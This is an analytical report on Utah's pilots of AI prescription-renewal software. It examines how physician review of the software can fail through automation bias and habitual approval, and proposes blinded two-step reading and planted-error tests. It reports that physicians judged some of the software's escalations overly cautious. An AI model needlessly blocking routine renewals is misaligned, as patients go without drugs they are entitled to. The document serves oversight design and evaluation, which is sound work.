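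The reviewing physicians' employer needs them to agree with the software at a high rate before it can leave the first phase. This could affect the results even if reviewers are honest, because many renewals are close calls and a small lean towards approval would be hard to detect in any one of them. The reviewers' opinions may also change the software. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after reviewers judged some of its escalations overly cautious. If the reviewers are too lenient, the software may become more lenient too, and the two would then agree even more often.

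Independent reviewers have a different weakness. They don't have to deal with the consequences when a patient runs out of tablets, so they may ask for more information than the patient's own doctor would. They would also need to learn how the service works before they start reviewing.

It would make sense for company physicians to decide what each patient receives and for outside physicians to re-read a random sample to produce the official agreement figures. Even at 519 seconds per case, re-reading 100 cases takes about 14 hours, which is little time to spend on evidence that might justify ending pre-issue review. Utah seems to be moving this way, since Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI Office has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data.

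### One reader or two

At Doctronic, one physician reads each decision, and a second reads the renewals for which the first asked for more information. The second physician thought most of these requests were unnecessary. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raised the published share of renewals rated appropriate from 91% to 97%.

A second opinion is useful for a patient whose renewal is on hold. But having the second physician review only the first one's objections can raise measured agreement but not lower it, because nobody rechecks the renewals that the first physician approved. Suppose that 10 out of 100 recommended renewals are wrong, and that each physician spots half of the wrong ones and never objects to a right one. The first physician objects to five, so agreement is 95%. The second reviews those five and approves two or three, raising agreement to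 97% or 98%, although only 90 of the renewals were right. Real reviewers also raise needless objections, and a second physician rightly removes some of them. But readers can't tell from the published figures how many of the removed objections were needless.

If both physicians read all 100 cases separately, at least one of them would spot seven or eight of the ten errors. British breast screening likewise has two readers examine each mammogram, and a further reader or a panel settles disagreements. The gain is smaller when both readers lack the same information. Two physicians who see only the software's notes will both miss a kidney problem that the patient never mentioned.

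Nolla's arrangement is closer to breast screening. According to Holland & Knight, two physicians review every prescription before the company submits it, and Cybernews adds that both must hold Utah licences. HealthDay mentions only one physician at this stage, perhaps to simplify.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before issue | One company physician reads every decision; a second reads queried renewals | Two Utah-licensed physicians read every prescription |
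| After issue | Every decision, with no stated deadline | Every prescription, weekly |
| Sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Outside check | Independent review begun by the state during the pilot | Physician chosen by the Medical Licensing Board oversees the reviews from the start |

Nolla has the better review design on paper, even though its creams are much safer than many of the tablets on Doctronic's list. Its advantage depends on details missing from the published accounts, including who pays the two physicians and whether each decides before seeing the other's opinion. If the second physician knows that a colleague has already approved a prescription, the second review may add little.

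The drugs that can do the most harm should get the strongest review. If Doctronic can't have two physicians review every renewal, it could assign two to apixaban renewals and one to loratadine renewals.

### How the software's answer affects reviewers

Reviewers who see the software's answer first may show automation bias, the excessive trust in computers that the American College of Physicians warns about. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who drew on research in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to limited attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. A physician clearing a queue of renewals at the end of the day works under roughly those conditions.

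Training in AI does not seem to stop physicians from following its mistakes. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial in which AI-trained physicians diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw error-free advice, and the other saw advice with deliberate mistakes in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that, among the 44 participants, the group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Part of that gap may simply reflect the loss of good advice in three cases, an effect the trial could not measure because no group worked without AI.

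*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two effects better. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

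In 48 of those decisions, the physician's own answer was right and the software's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the software's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the convincing citations at random, so the questions that came with them may have been harder. The result is still worrying for renewals because Doctronic's software applies clinical guidelines, and a wrong recommendation could come with a genuine guideline that doesn't fit the patient.

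Explaining an AI's recommendations to physicians does not reliably prevent them from accepting wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they also saw a visual explanation. It also reviews a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some of the explanations contained errors.

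Two pathology studies give lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%.

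The software was wrong in only 120 of the observations, and pathologists followed it into error in roughly one in ten of those, so the 0.2% is less reassuring than it looks. For a prescribing pilot, too, the useful figure is how many of the software's wrong recommendations the reviewers catch, which can't be determined from an overall agreement rate.

Physicians also reject good advice. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. So when a reviewer disagrees with the software, the reviewer may be wrong. Several of these experiments used models that are now at least one generation old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may find rarer mistakes harder to notice.

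A two-step review would let the physician both help evaluate the software and protect the patient. The physician would first read the patient's answers and the pharmacy record with the software's recommendation hidden, and record a decision to renew, refuse or ask for more information. The physician would then see the recommendation and warnings and make the final decision. The state would measure the software against the first decision, and the patient would benefit from a final decision that takes the software's warnings into account. Comparing the two decisions would also show how often the software changes a physician's mind, and in which direction.

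This order need not make care much worse for the patient. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The main drawback is the extra time, since the physician must form a view from scratch on every case. A pilot could use the two-step reading for all the risky drugs and a random share of the others.

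Hiding the software's recommendation works only if reviewers can't guess it. If their queue contains only renewals the software has approved, they know the recommendation before opening the file. The queue should also include unmarked cases that the software would refuse or escalate. Doctronic's contract doesn't specify whether reviewers see the software's decision first, but it describes them as reviewing "every AI-generated renewal decision", which suggests that they do.

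### Google's test of remote oversight

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on physicians who approve an AI's work from a distance. The Google study tested g-AMIE, which questions patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. It then drafts a clinical note and a message with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician later reads the draft alongside the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

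Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restrictions. The 20 overseeing physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, did not know whether a draft came from the AI or a human. They approved the AI's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. The approval rate was the same for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% for the early-career physicians.

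The AI's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. These percentages come from an automated rater, but independent physicians also preferred the AI's diagnoses.

The experienced doctors overseeing the AI added little. Their edits to its drafts did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. Most drafts were already right, so there was often nothing to improve. But independent physicians rated the overseer's decision favourably in only half of the AI's cases, and their most common complaint was that the overseer hadn't edited the notes appropriately. Overseers approved drafts that needed changes and made unnecessary changes to some others.

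Overseeing the AI took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That saving may not apply to renewals. Many clinics approve a renewal in under a minute without speaking to the patient, so a physician who properly reads an AI's interview could spend longer than the clinic does now. The review might well be safer, but it would not relieve the shortage of physicians.

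Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't replicate existing practice and probably underestimates clinicians, who were working in an unfamiliar way. Google was also testing its own system, and diagnosing a new complaint is harder than renewing a familiar drug. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many errors Doctronic's reviewers miss, but better evidence that experience as a physician doesn't by itself make someone good at checking an AI's work. This suggests that a pilot should train and test its reviewers.

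### Whether the reviewer can question the patient

Google's system asked about only 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, and the human groups did worse. A physician who reads the transcript may notice that a question is missing but can't know what the patient would have answered, so it was important that overseers could request a follow-up.

Doctronic's published agreement figures are based on the information that the software gathered, so they fairly test whether it reasoned well from the answers it received, but not whether those answers were true or complete. Yet the contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires reviewers to assess the "accuracy of medication history taking". A physician can check from a transcript that the software recorded the patient's words correctly, but needs a record or a conversation to find out whether the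 patient takes the tablets every day or had a blood test in March.

The same contract may discourage that conversation. It protects named prescribers from certain state discipline only if they do not "interact directly with a patient". A physician who individually approves a renewal may already fall outside that protection, because approving a renewal is more than being named as its prescriber. But a cautious physician who reads the clause could decide it is safer not to phone the patient. The state should make clear that reviewers lose no protection by contacting a patient.

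A nurse or pharmacist from outside the company could call a random sample of 50 patients, since calling everyone would defeat the purpose of the service. The caller would repeat the important questions and, with the patients' consent, compare the answers with their medical records. If three of the 50 turned out to have a condition that should have stopped the renewal, the overseer would learn about a fault that reading transcripts could not reveal. The calls would also protect the patients who received them, as long as the caller could reach a physician the same day.

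### Settling and grading disagreements

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally. A reviewer who would have renewed loratadine when the software refused affects the rate as much as one who stopped apixaban for a patient with internal bleeding. Disagreements therefore need to be graded by how serious they are.

Doctronic itself grades the disagreements that physician reviewers raise, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has reported none above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is encouraging, but if a physician wrongly agrees to renew flecainide, there is no disagreement to grade, so the figures could omit the most serious mistakes.

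Outside physicians should do the grading without knowing which of the two answers came from the software. They should grade what could reasonably have happened to the patient as well as what did happen, because most people who get an unsuitable renewal come to no harm. It would also help to give them some cases where the software and the reviewer agreed. If they regularly found a risk in those cases, the overseer would have good reason to distrust the agreement rate.

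The public results should show the first reviewer's decision next to the final one. A panel may be right to overrule a nervous reviewer, but readers should be able to see how often it does so. The results should also separate renewals that the software wrongly approved from those it wrongly refused or escalated, because the remedies differ. Loosening the approval criteria to reduce wrong refusals and escalations can easily lead to more wrong approvals.

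### Whether physician review meets the standard of care

Utah's main defence of Doctronic's first phase was that a physician reviews every decision. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says this means the pilot is "already operating safely at the standard of care". Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, also counts the phased review among the pilot's "meaningful safeguards", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

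The state's view has a serious case behind it. A licensed physician makes each decision, as in an ordinary clinic, and can read a structured interview that many clinics never conduct. If a practice may renew lisinopril after a glance at the chart, it is hard to see why a physician who reads the full interview would provide worse care. Doctronic's reviewers also don't appear to approve everything, since they questioned about 9% of the renewals the software recommended.

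The objection is that reviewers come to approve by habit. The standard of care depends on what a reasonably careful physician would do for the patient, and a signature doesn't show that anyone did it. A reviewer who sees hundreds of sound recommendations will expect the next one to be sound. In a 2005 visual search study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for a target in cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reading renewals works similarly, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves and errors become rarer.

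Expectations inside the company could add to this. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's medical adviser, told KSL that the first hundred patients were critically important. But he also said that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases and that this was "just a chance to do it live". A reviewer who agrees with the second remark may see the review as a formality.

The state's claim is reasonable for drugs like loratadine, where the interview covers nearly everything a careful prescriber would want to know. It is much less convincing for levothyroxine or apixaban if the reviewer has no recent test results, because reading the software's notes carefully can't make up for their absence. In either case, the claim assumes that reviewers pay attention, and the state has published nothing that tests this assumption.

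### Signs that reviewers approve by habit

Reading times are the easiest to check, because the reviewing software can record when a physician opens a case and when they decide. At an ordinary reading speed, a 1,000-word transcript takes about four minutes. A physician who approves it in 20 seconds has not read it, though they may have read a summary. Short times matter less for vitamin D than for a blood thinner, so the overseer should compare them by drug. It should also look for times that get shorter over a long session or from month to month.

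Near-total agreement between physicians and the software is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped checking its recommendations. Comparing reviewers helps distinguish the two if the company assigns cases at random. When one physician agrees with 99.9% of recommendations and four colleagues agree with about 92%, differences between their patients are unlikely to explain the gap.

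Planting errors is the best way to tell whether reviewers approve prescriptions because the software is good or because they are not paying attention. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. A prescribing pilot could add invented patients to the queue, such as a woman who mentions halfway through the interview that she is pregnant and for whom the software wrongly recommends lisinopril. The system would stop these prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy. Someone outside the company should write the cases, and reviewers should know that some are planted but not which ones.

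The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would also help estimate the software's true error rate. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, and find real errors in 3% of recommendations. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the true error rate is about 4%.

Reviewers may resent being tested with planted errors, and each planted case takes time away from a real patient. Two planted cases for every 100 real ones take little time, though, and seeing an occasional error may keep reviewers more alert. A physician who misses several planted errors should get feedback and a lighter queue before anyone considers discipline, because the cause is often too many cases in a row. The overseer should also have someone else re-read a sample of that physician's earlier approvals, starting with the drugs that could do the most harm, and call any patient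 whose prescription looks unsafe.

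## Reading the results of the first trials

The evidence on Doctronic's software comes mainly from a study of urgent-care visits that the company released in July 2025, before Utah signed the pilot agreement, and from the state's summary of the pilot's first five months, published in May 2026. Both mostly report concordance, the share of the software's decisions that a clinician agreed with. The highest figure, 99.2%, comes from the urgent-care study and is of little use to an overseer judging renewals.

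### The urgent-care study

In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025), Doctronic's founders and several colleagues looked back at 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits and compared the software's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians'. A language model judged whether they matched, without being told which was which, and human experts reviewed the disagreements. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, the experts preferred the software's in 36.1% of cases and the clinician's in 9.3%, and considered the rest equally good. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported in January that the study had not yet passed peer review.

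The software and the clinician chose different top diagnoses for about 95 of the 500 patients, but their treatment plans did not align for only four, so at least 91 patients had different diagnoses but aligned plans. This can easily happen in urgent care, where one clinician may call a sore throat a cold, another may call it viral pharyngitis, and both will recommend rest and ibuprofen. A high rate of aligned plans is less impressive when many patients need much the same treatment.

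A renewal poses a different problem because the diagnosis is often years old and the prescriber has to decide whether the drug and dose still suit the patient. Software that recognises sinusitis may still miss that someone on metformin is losing kidney function. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy warned in its May memorandum against treating an emergency prescription and a long-term renewal as interchangeable.

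Even so, officials said the study helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that it convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely. Fortune later described the company's claim more loosely, as matching human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, which a reader could easily take to include renewals.

Adam Oskowitz went further and called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. Agreement with clinicians can't support that claim, because an AI that copied every clinician perfectly, mistakes included, would score 100%. The experts' verdict on the disputed diagnoses is better evidence, but it covers fewer than 100 cases and concerns diagnosis rather than renewals. The study was a fair reason to try the software on renewals while physicians approved each one,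 but it gave little reason to expect that their approval would soon be unnecessary.

### The first five months

The state's summary, as Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget report it, is the first public evidence on renewals themselves. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each one agreed 91% of the time. The software escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab work. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

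| Software's decision | First physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The 91% covers only the first two rows. Across all 100 requests, the first physician agreed with the software about 85 times. But most renewal requests are straightforward. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed, even a program that recommended every renewal without asking any questions would have matched the physicians about three quarters of the time.

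The important cases for safety are those that a physician would not simply have renewed. There were about 25 of these per 100 requests, and the software recommended renewal in six, so it missed about a quarter of the cases in which the first physician saw a reason to pause. Some of the reasons were probably minor. TechTarget gives confirmatory laboratory results as an example of what the reviewers wanted, and many patients with an overdue blood test are well. But many clinics' own protocols require some of these results, such as a potassium test before renewing lisinopril.

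These queries also show that the 91% agreement depends on which laboratory results the software receives as well as on how it reasons. If Utah's newer requirements on health records bring in more results, agreement could rise without any improvement in the model. It could also fall if the results reveal problems that neither the software nor the reviewers could see before.

Physicians faulted a much larger share of the escalations than of the recommendations, which supports Zach Boyd's remark that the software has been too cautious. The gap is smaller when counted per 100 requests, with about nine faulted escalations and six faulted recommendations. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the AI Office calls overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" and says it isn't rushing to reduce it.

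Neither article gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare warns that the sample is small. The state probably has the numbers, because Doctronic's monthly reports must list the requests, the acceptances and denials, and the physicians' decisions, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits. Publishing the counts would let readers judge how precise the 91% figure is. If it came from 100 recommendations, its 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 recommendations, the interval would be about 89% to 93%.

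Even those ranges are valid only if the cases are independent. Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many customers come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. A patient who renews three drugs in a week gives the software much the same medical history each time, so those three cases are weaker evidence than cases from three different patients.

### What the second physician changed

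The summary also highlights that at least one of two physicians accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Counting a renewal as accepted when either physician agrees can only raise the acceptance rate compared with relying on one of them alone.

Suppose that two physicians each accept 91% of recommendations, independently of each other. Neither will accept 0.8% of them (0.09 × 0.09), so at least one will accept the other 99.2%. (The match with the urgent-care figure is a coincidence.) If both had to accept, agreement would be about 83% (0.91 × 0.91). The agreement rate for the same two physicians could therefore be 83%, 91% or 99%, depending on how the company counts their opinions.

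Doctronic's result was lower than 99% because the second physicians accepted only about two thirds of the queried renewals. If the first physicians had queried renewals at random, the second physicians would have accepted about 91% of those renewals. So the queried cases seem to have been more doubtful than average, even though the second physicians considered most of the queries unnecessary. Chance could explain some of the difference in a small sample, and a physician who knows a colleague has queried a case may review it more cautiously.

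Both physicians had doubts about roughly two renewals per 100 requests. If the state wants an outside clinician to read only a few cases, it should start with those.

Doctronic's own physicians made all these judgements. The state has begun an independent review, but the May percentages were still current in October. That month, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) repeated them for Hungarian readers and described physicians as still approving every recommendation.

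The newer pilots can't yet add much evidence. August AI and Nolla Health had not started when Utah approved their agreements on 2 October, according to *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA*, an article on a French technology site. When Holland & Knight described their plans a month later, Nolla had been prescribing for at most four weeks. Legion Health has had an agreement since about March but doesn't appear to have published any results.

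### What happened to the patients

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is good news, but physicians had approved every renewal, so the result reflects their review as well as the software's performance. Some harms are also slow or easy to miss. Too much levothyroxine can thin a patient's bones for years before a fracture, and nobody is likely to connect the fracture with a renewal. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among a few hundred patients.

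When the office stated that no disagreement rated above "minor-to-moderate risk," it had received only two monthly reports, so the statement covers only the earliest cases. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

Even perfect agreement with physicians would not show that patients do well. Suppose the software recommends renewing a woman's lisinopril and the physician agrees, but her potassium is dangerously high and neither has that information. This counts as a success in the pilot. Now suppose a physician questions a renewal of apixaban, and the patient runs out while waiting for a blood test and has a stroke. This counts as a disagreement, although following the software's recommendation might have prevented the stroke.

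A study in Kenya shows that reducing clinicians' errors may not visibly improve patients' health. Robert Korom and colleagues reported in 2025 on 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health, which carried out the study with OpenAI. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI language model, that warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among these clinicians. But when the researchers asked patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Benefits can be hard to detect because most people with a minor illness recover whatever the clinician does, and most people on a stable blood pressure drug have no problems in a given month.

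Utah therefore needs to measure outcomes directly, including how many days patients go without their drugs and how often they are hospitalized, and to compare Doctronic's users with similar people who renew in the ordinary way. Finding similar people will be difficult because the users may differ from other patients in unknown ways, as the AI Office conceded in its memorandum. The software will look safer than it is if its users are mostly healthy people who are comfortable online, but it may look more dangerous than it is if many of them have no regular doctor.

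Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts". This is decent evidence that customers find the service convenient, but it doesn't show that their treatment is right, because a patient whose dose has been too high for a year may be as happy to renew it for $4 as one whose dose is correct.

### How often human prescribers make mistakes

John Whyte, of the American Medical Association, argued in Fortune that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. The same is true of physicians, who renew far more prescriptions than Doctronic does. An overseer should therefore compare the software's error rate with physicians' actual error rates. Pharmacists and physicians have measured those rates in several ways, though none of the studies below isolates renewals.

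Anthony Avery and colleagues published the best-known English study in 2013. Pharmacists reviewed the records of 1,777 patients at 15 general practices, and a panel decided which of the problems they found were errors. The team identified a prescribing or monitoring error in 296 of 6,048 prescription items, or 4.9%. Most errors were mild or moderate, but 11 items, or about one in 550, had a severe error.

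This doesn't show that English doctors make errors half as often as Doctronic's software. Physicians queried 9% of the software's recommendations, but a request for more information isn't a finding of error. Avery's team also counted faults such as incomplete instructions on the prescription, which software can easily avoid. But the pharmacists had the practices' records, so they could spot missed blood tests that a reviewer reading only Doctronic's interview might not know about.

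Missed tests are common in ordinary care. In 2015 Jill Stocks and colleagues searched the records of 526 British practices for specific hazards. About 5% of the patients at risk had received a potentially hazardous prescription, and about 12% of those who needed monitoring had not had the recommended test. Doctronic could therefore reasonably argue that a reviewer who holds a renewal until the patient has a blood test may be applying a stricter standard than many practices do.

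Some harm in ordinary care comes from poor communication, which the software could plausibly improve. Tejal Gandhi and colleagues surveyed 661 outpatients in the Boston area and reported in 2003 that 25% had suffered an adverse drug event. The researchers judged that better care could have shortened or eased 51 of the events. In 32 of these, the physician had not responded to the patient's symptoms, and in the other 19, the patient had not mentioned them. Doctronic's software asks about side effects at every renewal, so patients should report more of them. Someone must still act on the answers, because the software can't change the dose.

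Physicians also disagree with one another, so even an excellent system would fall short of 100% agreement with them. Raw agreement is a poor way to compare pairs of reviewers, since two people who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

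In Doctronic's pilot, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physicians would apparently have renewed about 74%. If the two had decided independently, they would have agreed in about 61% of cases (0.72 × 0.74 + 0.28 × 0.26). They actually agreed in about 85%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or roughly 0.6, which statisticians usually consider moderate to substantial agreement. The true figure may be lower if the physicians saw the software's recommendation before deciding.

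Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer found much weaker agreement in a 2001 study of 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals. Trained internists read the records and judged whether better care could have prevented each death. Their reliability score was 0.34, where 1 is perfect. The study shows that a physician's reading of a file is an uncertain standard for measuring software. Its score can't serve as a benchmark for the pilot, however, because deciding whether a death was preventable is much harder than deciding whether to renew loratadine.

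The definition of agreement can affect the results as much as the choice of readers. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with an AI system called Doctorina on 150 primary care cases. The physicians' diagnosis matched the reference in 57% of cases and Doctorina's in 82%. Also counting matches with the reference's alternative diagnoses raised these figures to 85% and 97%. Most of the physicians' apparent errors were therefore diagnoses that the reference listed as possible alternatives.

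The fairest comparison would apply Avery's method to both Doctronic and ordinary clinics. Pharmacists with full records could review several hundred renewals from each, for the same drugs, without knowing where each renewal came from. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether the software makes more mistakes than the physicians whose work it may replace.

### Language models and medication decisions

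Other tests of language models help show where a renewal system is likely to fail, although none used Doctronic's software. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) tested two systems on 254 invented cases. GPT-5 with a basic prompt got the diagnosis right in 87% of cases but the treatment right in 38%. A system that questioned the patient at greater length, with about 12 exchanges per case, got the diagnosis right in 91% and the treatment right in 54%.

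Doctronic's urgent-care study found the reverse, with treatments matching more often than diagnoses. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since requiring particular treatments is a stricter test than checking whether two plans are compatible. The benchmark also suggests that asking more questions improves treatment decisions, which supports Doctronic's use of a long interview, though the two systems may have differed in other ways.

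An interview helps only if the system asks the right questions. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care physicians with AI systems in 120 telehealth encounters, 30 for each of four groups. The physicians scored 90% for the quality of their management plans, and a system called AI co-clinician scored 82%. With so few encounters, chance could account for that gap. The system fell furthest behind in a few areas, including empathy and taking a thorough medical history. History-taking matters more than empathy for Doctronic, because a renewal can depend on a hospital stay or a diagnosis that the patient doesn't think to mention.

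A study of real patients suggests that better access to records would solve only part of this problem. In a preprint from December 2025, Oliver Normand and colleagues, including Avery, gave a language model the primary care records of 277 patients in north-west England and asked it to review the safety of their medicines. An expert clinician then graded its reviews. The model flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83% of those who had none. But it both identified all the problems and proposed the right remedies for only 47% of the patients.

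The model usually got the relevant facts about the drugs right. Its more common error was misapplying them to the patient, for example by following a standard guideline when the patient's circumstances called for something else. It also gave overconfident answers when the record left room for doubt. Newer models may do better, but an overseer should test Doctronic's software for these faults.

The study is more encouraging for renewals than it looks from the 47% alone. A renewal system can escalate any patient who seems to have a problem, so it doesn't have to find the right remedy, and this model missed none of the patients with problems. If Doctronic's software had the same records and did equally well, it could safely leave the harder decisions to a physician, though it would escalate some patients needlessly.

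## Setting the conditions for automated renewal

Utah will eventually have to decide whether Doctronic's software may send a lisinopril renewal to the pharmacy before a physician has seen it. The state has mostly tied such decisions to a set number of reviewed cases and, for two of the four companies, a minimum rate of agreement with physicians. These figures differ widely between companies, and none of the case counts is large enough to rule out rare but dangerous errors.

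### The conditions in Utah's agreements

| Company | Review before issue | Review after issue | Later sampling | Published pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients as signed; now 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | None |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
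| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| August AI | Yes, number not reported | In later phases | Not reported | None reported |

Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets benchmarks for each phase but no pass marks. The first phase measures the share of eligible requests that the software approves, how often it agrees with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds customer satisfaction and speed. Only the agreement rate directly compares the software's decisions with a clinician's. None of the benchmarks counts injured patients, although Doctronic must separately report any harm it learns of.

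The approval share is an odd benchmark for safety. The contract doesn't make clear whether a higher share is better, but a company that assumes higher is better has a reason to approve doubtful requests rather than escalate them. That incentive would undercut the AI Office's principle that companies should gain nothing by escalating less.

Officials have described a stricter test than the one in the contract. The Utah Department of Commerce told the Medical Licensing Board in April that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it leaves the first phase. According to the FAQ from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a clinical tool ordinarily must reach a numeric agreement rate, and missing a benchmark "stops the advance". But the FAQ's list of changes to Doctronic's contract doesn't include such a rate, so outsiders can't tell how much disagreement would stop Doctronic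 from advancing.

Legion's conditions are much clearer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests, so physicians may disagree with the software at most four times, and at most nine times on the next 1,000 requests. Doctronic's early results would have failed both tests, even if a renewal counted as correct whenever either of two physicians accepted it.

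Nolla has a lower agreement threshold, which is defensible because two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams for the same face. The number of cases it needs is less clear. The FAQ requires 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases", but HealthDay reports that prescriptions are reviewed before issue for only 100 patients. Both can be true only if many patients receive several prescriptions or the state extends that stage. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the next stage would cover about 500 patients, while HealthDay reports 400. He probably included the first 100 patients, since NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that monthly sampling begins after 500 prescriptions.

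August AI also starts with review before prescriptions are issued and moves to review afterward, according to Holland & Knight. The company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, according to HealthDay. Neither account gives a number of cases or a pass mark for making the change. These thresholds matter because the new pilots could eventually provide medications without human review, as *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports.

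The state's descriptions of these phases specify a number of cases but no minimum time. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the service in its first year. At 20,000 a year, the first 250 patients would arrive in less than five days, before any of them had finished a 30-day supply. Doctronic's first phase has lasted more than seven months, but a company with a popular app could complete the required cases in a week.

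### Whether the 250 applied to each drug class

Several early accounts greatly overstated the size of Doctronic's first phase. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* described physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, as did Sheppard Mullin. The signed contract required review for the first 250 patients in total and didn't mention classes. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, in *JAMA Health Forum*, reported this correctly. Dinsmore also left out the second phase and described 10% sampling as starting right after the first 250 renewals.

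The law firms' description is closer to the present arrangement, in which each "medication group" needs its own 250 prescriptions.

The FAQ doesn't define a medication group. If the groups follow the headings in Doctronic's formulary, there are at least nine, and physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before they are issued. That is a large improvement, but the headings are broad. One covers aspirin, apixaban and clopidogrel. Another, "Inflammation/Pain", includes loratadine, prednisone and ketorolac, so reviewing 250 prescriptions, mostly for hay fever tablets, could lead to automated renewal of prednisone.

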